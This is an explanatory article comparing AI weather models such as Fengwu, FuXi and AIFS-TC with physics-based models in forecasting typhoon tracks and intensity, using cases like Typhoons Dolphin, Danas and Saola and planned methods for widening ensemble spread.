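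At midday on 7 August, Japanese time, Dolphin was near the island of Yoronjima, east of the East China Sea. The Japan Meteorological Agency expected it to make landfall between Zhejiang and northern Fujian, according to Weathernews' *Typhoon DOLPHIN* (2026). Weathernews' *Active Typhoon Update* (2026) records that the typhoon came ashore near Yuhuan in Zhejiang about 54 hours later, at 17:30 Chinese time on 9 August, and made a second landfall near Yueqing 70 minutes after that. The forecast was right, though its range covered several hundred kilometres of coast.

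Fengwu, an AI model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, made a much more precise forecast. The chief technology officer of Techwind, which applies Fengwu in industry, told Reuters that the model predicted the landfall five days ahead to within 30 km and 30 minutes. Fengwu's average five-day error in 2024 was 343 km in Hong Kong's runs and 315 km in Shanghai's, so 30 km is about a tenth of its usual error. Several AI models run at least twice a day, so one run will sometimes come this close by luck, and a company has an incentive to publicize it.

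Official forecasts can be just as accurate. The NHC's forecast four days before Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica in October 2025 had a track error of only 20 km, according to NOAA, the centre's parent agency. The models had disagreed widely about that storm.

Official bulletins give only one track, so those for Dolphin cannot show whether AI or physics-based models contributed more. Hong Kong's forecasters generally combine tracks from several models of both kinds. When the models disagree, Lai writes, the forecasters consider each model's past performance, stability and fit with the latest observations. Japanese researchers tested such combinations on all the storms of 2021 to 2024, using four physics-based and three AI models, and found that averaging both kinds was more accurate than averaging AI models alone.

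An agency could already draw the central track partly from AI models and use physics-based models for the uncertainty circle around it. KMA's *Typhoon Information* (2026), a Korean bulletin issued early on 7 August, puts a circle of 40 km radius around Dolphin's predicted position 12 hours ahead, with a 70% probability that the storm will be inside it. Japan publishes similar circles and sizes them with its physics-based ensemble. FuXi-CNOPs would have to produce reliable circles as well as a good central track, but its forecasts spread too little on the later days, so its circles would be too small.

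Typhoon Danas, in July 2025, shows why forecasters want to compare both kinds of model. On 30 June, before the storm had formed, the physics-based models predicted that it would cross the open Pacific. The AI models correctly predicted that it would enter the South China Sea, but wrongly that it would then head towards western Guangdong. A day later most of them predicted the right-angled turn towards Taiwan, which the physics-based models did not predict until 2 and 3 July. Starting data mattered here too. 王潔如, 林欣弘 and colleagues (2025) found in *人工智慧技術在氣象災害預警的應用* that GraphCast forecast Danas's track well with ECMWF's data but was far off with the American data.

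### Winds that are too weak

People on the coast also need to know how strong the wind will be, how far it will extend and how much rain will fall. AI models that forecast tracks well have often forecast wind strength poorly. In 2024, Hong Kong's FuXi forecasts underestimated the storms' maximum winds by an average of 51 km/h three days ahead. When Super Typhoon Saola approached Hong Kong in 2023, Pangu-Weather forecast its track roughly correctly but badly underestimated its winds, predicting no more than a gale when the physics-based models generally predicted storm to hurricane force.

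The weakness in intensity forecasts comes partly from the coarse grid and partly from training that favours smooth forecasts, and is not inherent in AI. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's average intensity error three days ahead was 27 km/h, the same as the NHC's, compared with 55 km/h for ECMWF's physics-based model. DeepMind's cyclone model was trained on the recorded strength of past storms. For most other AI models, researchers are trying to correct the intensity forecast after the model has produced it.

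ECMWF's AIFS-TC is a correction of this kind. It learns the errors that the centre's AI weather model tends to make and leaves the model itself unchanged. One part applies decision trees to summary figures, such as the storm's predicted track and strength, and the other applies a neural network to maps of the air around the storm. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025 (*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, 2026). It cut the average bias in maximum wind from about −54 km/h to −4 km/h, and the typical error to about 20 km/h.

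Storms that strengthen by at least 56 km/h within a day are harder to forecast. AIFS-TC reduced the intensity error for these storms from around 130 km/h to 43 km/h, but still underestimated some peaks. In August 2026, the team's next steps included running it in real time. China's National Meteorological Center says a similar correction reduced the average intensity error of global AI models by 40%.

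Other forecasters use physics-based models to simulate the storm's core. The Hong Kong Observatory feeds the broad winds from a global AI model into a high-resolution regional model, which then computes the detail from the equations of motion. In a case study, this method captured the rapid strengthening of Super Typhoon Yagi in 2024. The hybrid version of the Shanghai Typhoon Model also combines AI forecasts with a regional physics-based model.

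The Shanghai Typhoon Institute used China's official scoring rules to compare the hybrid with several AI models, ECMWF's physics-based model and the original Shanghai model for all the typhoons of 2024. *Intelligent Shanghai Typhoon Model (ISTM)* (2025) reports that the hybrid did best for both track and intensity, especially up to four days ahead. The hybrid may therefore be a stronger rival to FuXi-CNOPs on Chinese typhoons than a pure AI ensemble or ECMWF's ensemble. The institute's researchers have since built an AI model that imitates the hybrid's detailed output with less computing.

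### The planned extensions

C-NFSV, the method with which Duan and Li's team plans to perturb the model as well as the starting state, extends the search behind the CNOPs. In simplified form, each FuXi step becomes

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₙ) + *f*,

where *F* is the ordinary forecast step and *f* is a small change to the result. The search looks for the starting perturbation *δx* and the model perturbation *f* that together alter the forecast most, with a limit on the size of each. The backward pass that supplies the gradient for *δx* can supply the one for *f* as well, so the extra computing per round should be modest.

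This would directly address the system's shortage of spread, because *f* would keep pushing the members apart after the starting perturbations had had most of their effect. But a search over 12 hours covers only two of the forecast's twenty steps. The team would have to apply an *f* chosen for the first 12 hours to the remaining four and a half days, or lengthen the window and use more computing time. A large *f* could also drive FuXi into states unlike any in its training data.

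Hu reports that the team also wants to improve intensity forecasts and then extend the method to heavy rain and severe convection. Better perturbations of the starting state will probably not be enough to improve intensity forecasts. Shi and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's storms were too weak whatever starting data they used, and if FuXi behaves the same way, the storms in all 31 members will be too weak. The team could apply a correction like AIFS-TC to each member or pass the members to a regional model, though running a regional model 31 times would use up much of the computing that FuXi saves. Forecasting severe convection is further off still, because a thunderstorm is smaller than one of FuXi's 28 km grid boxes.
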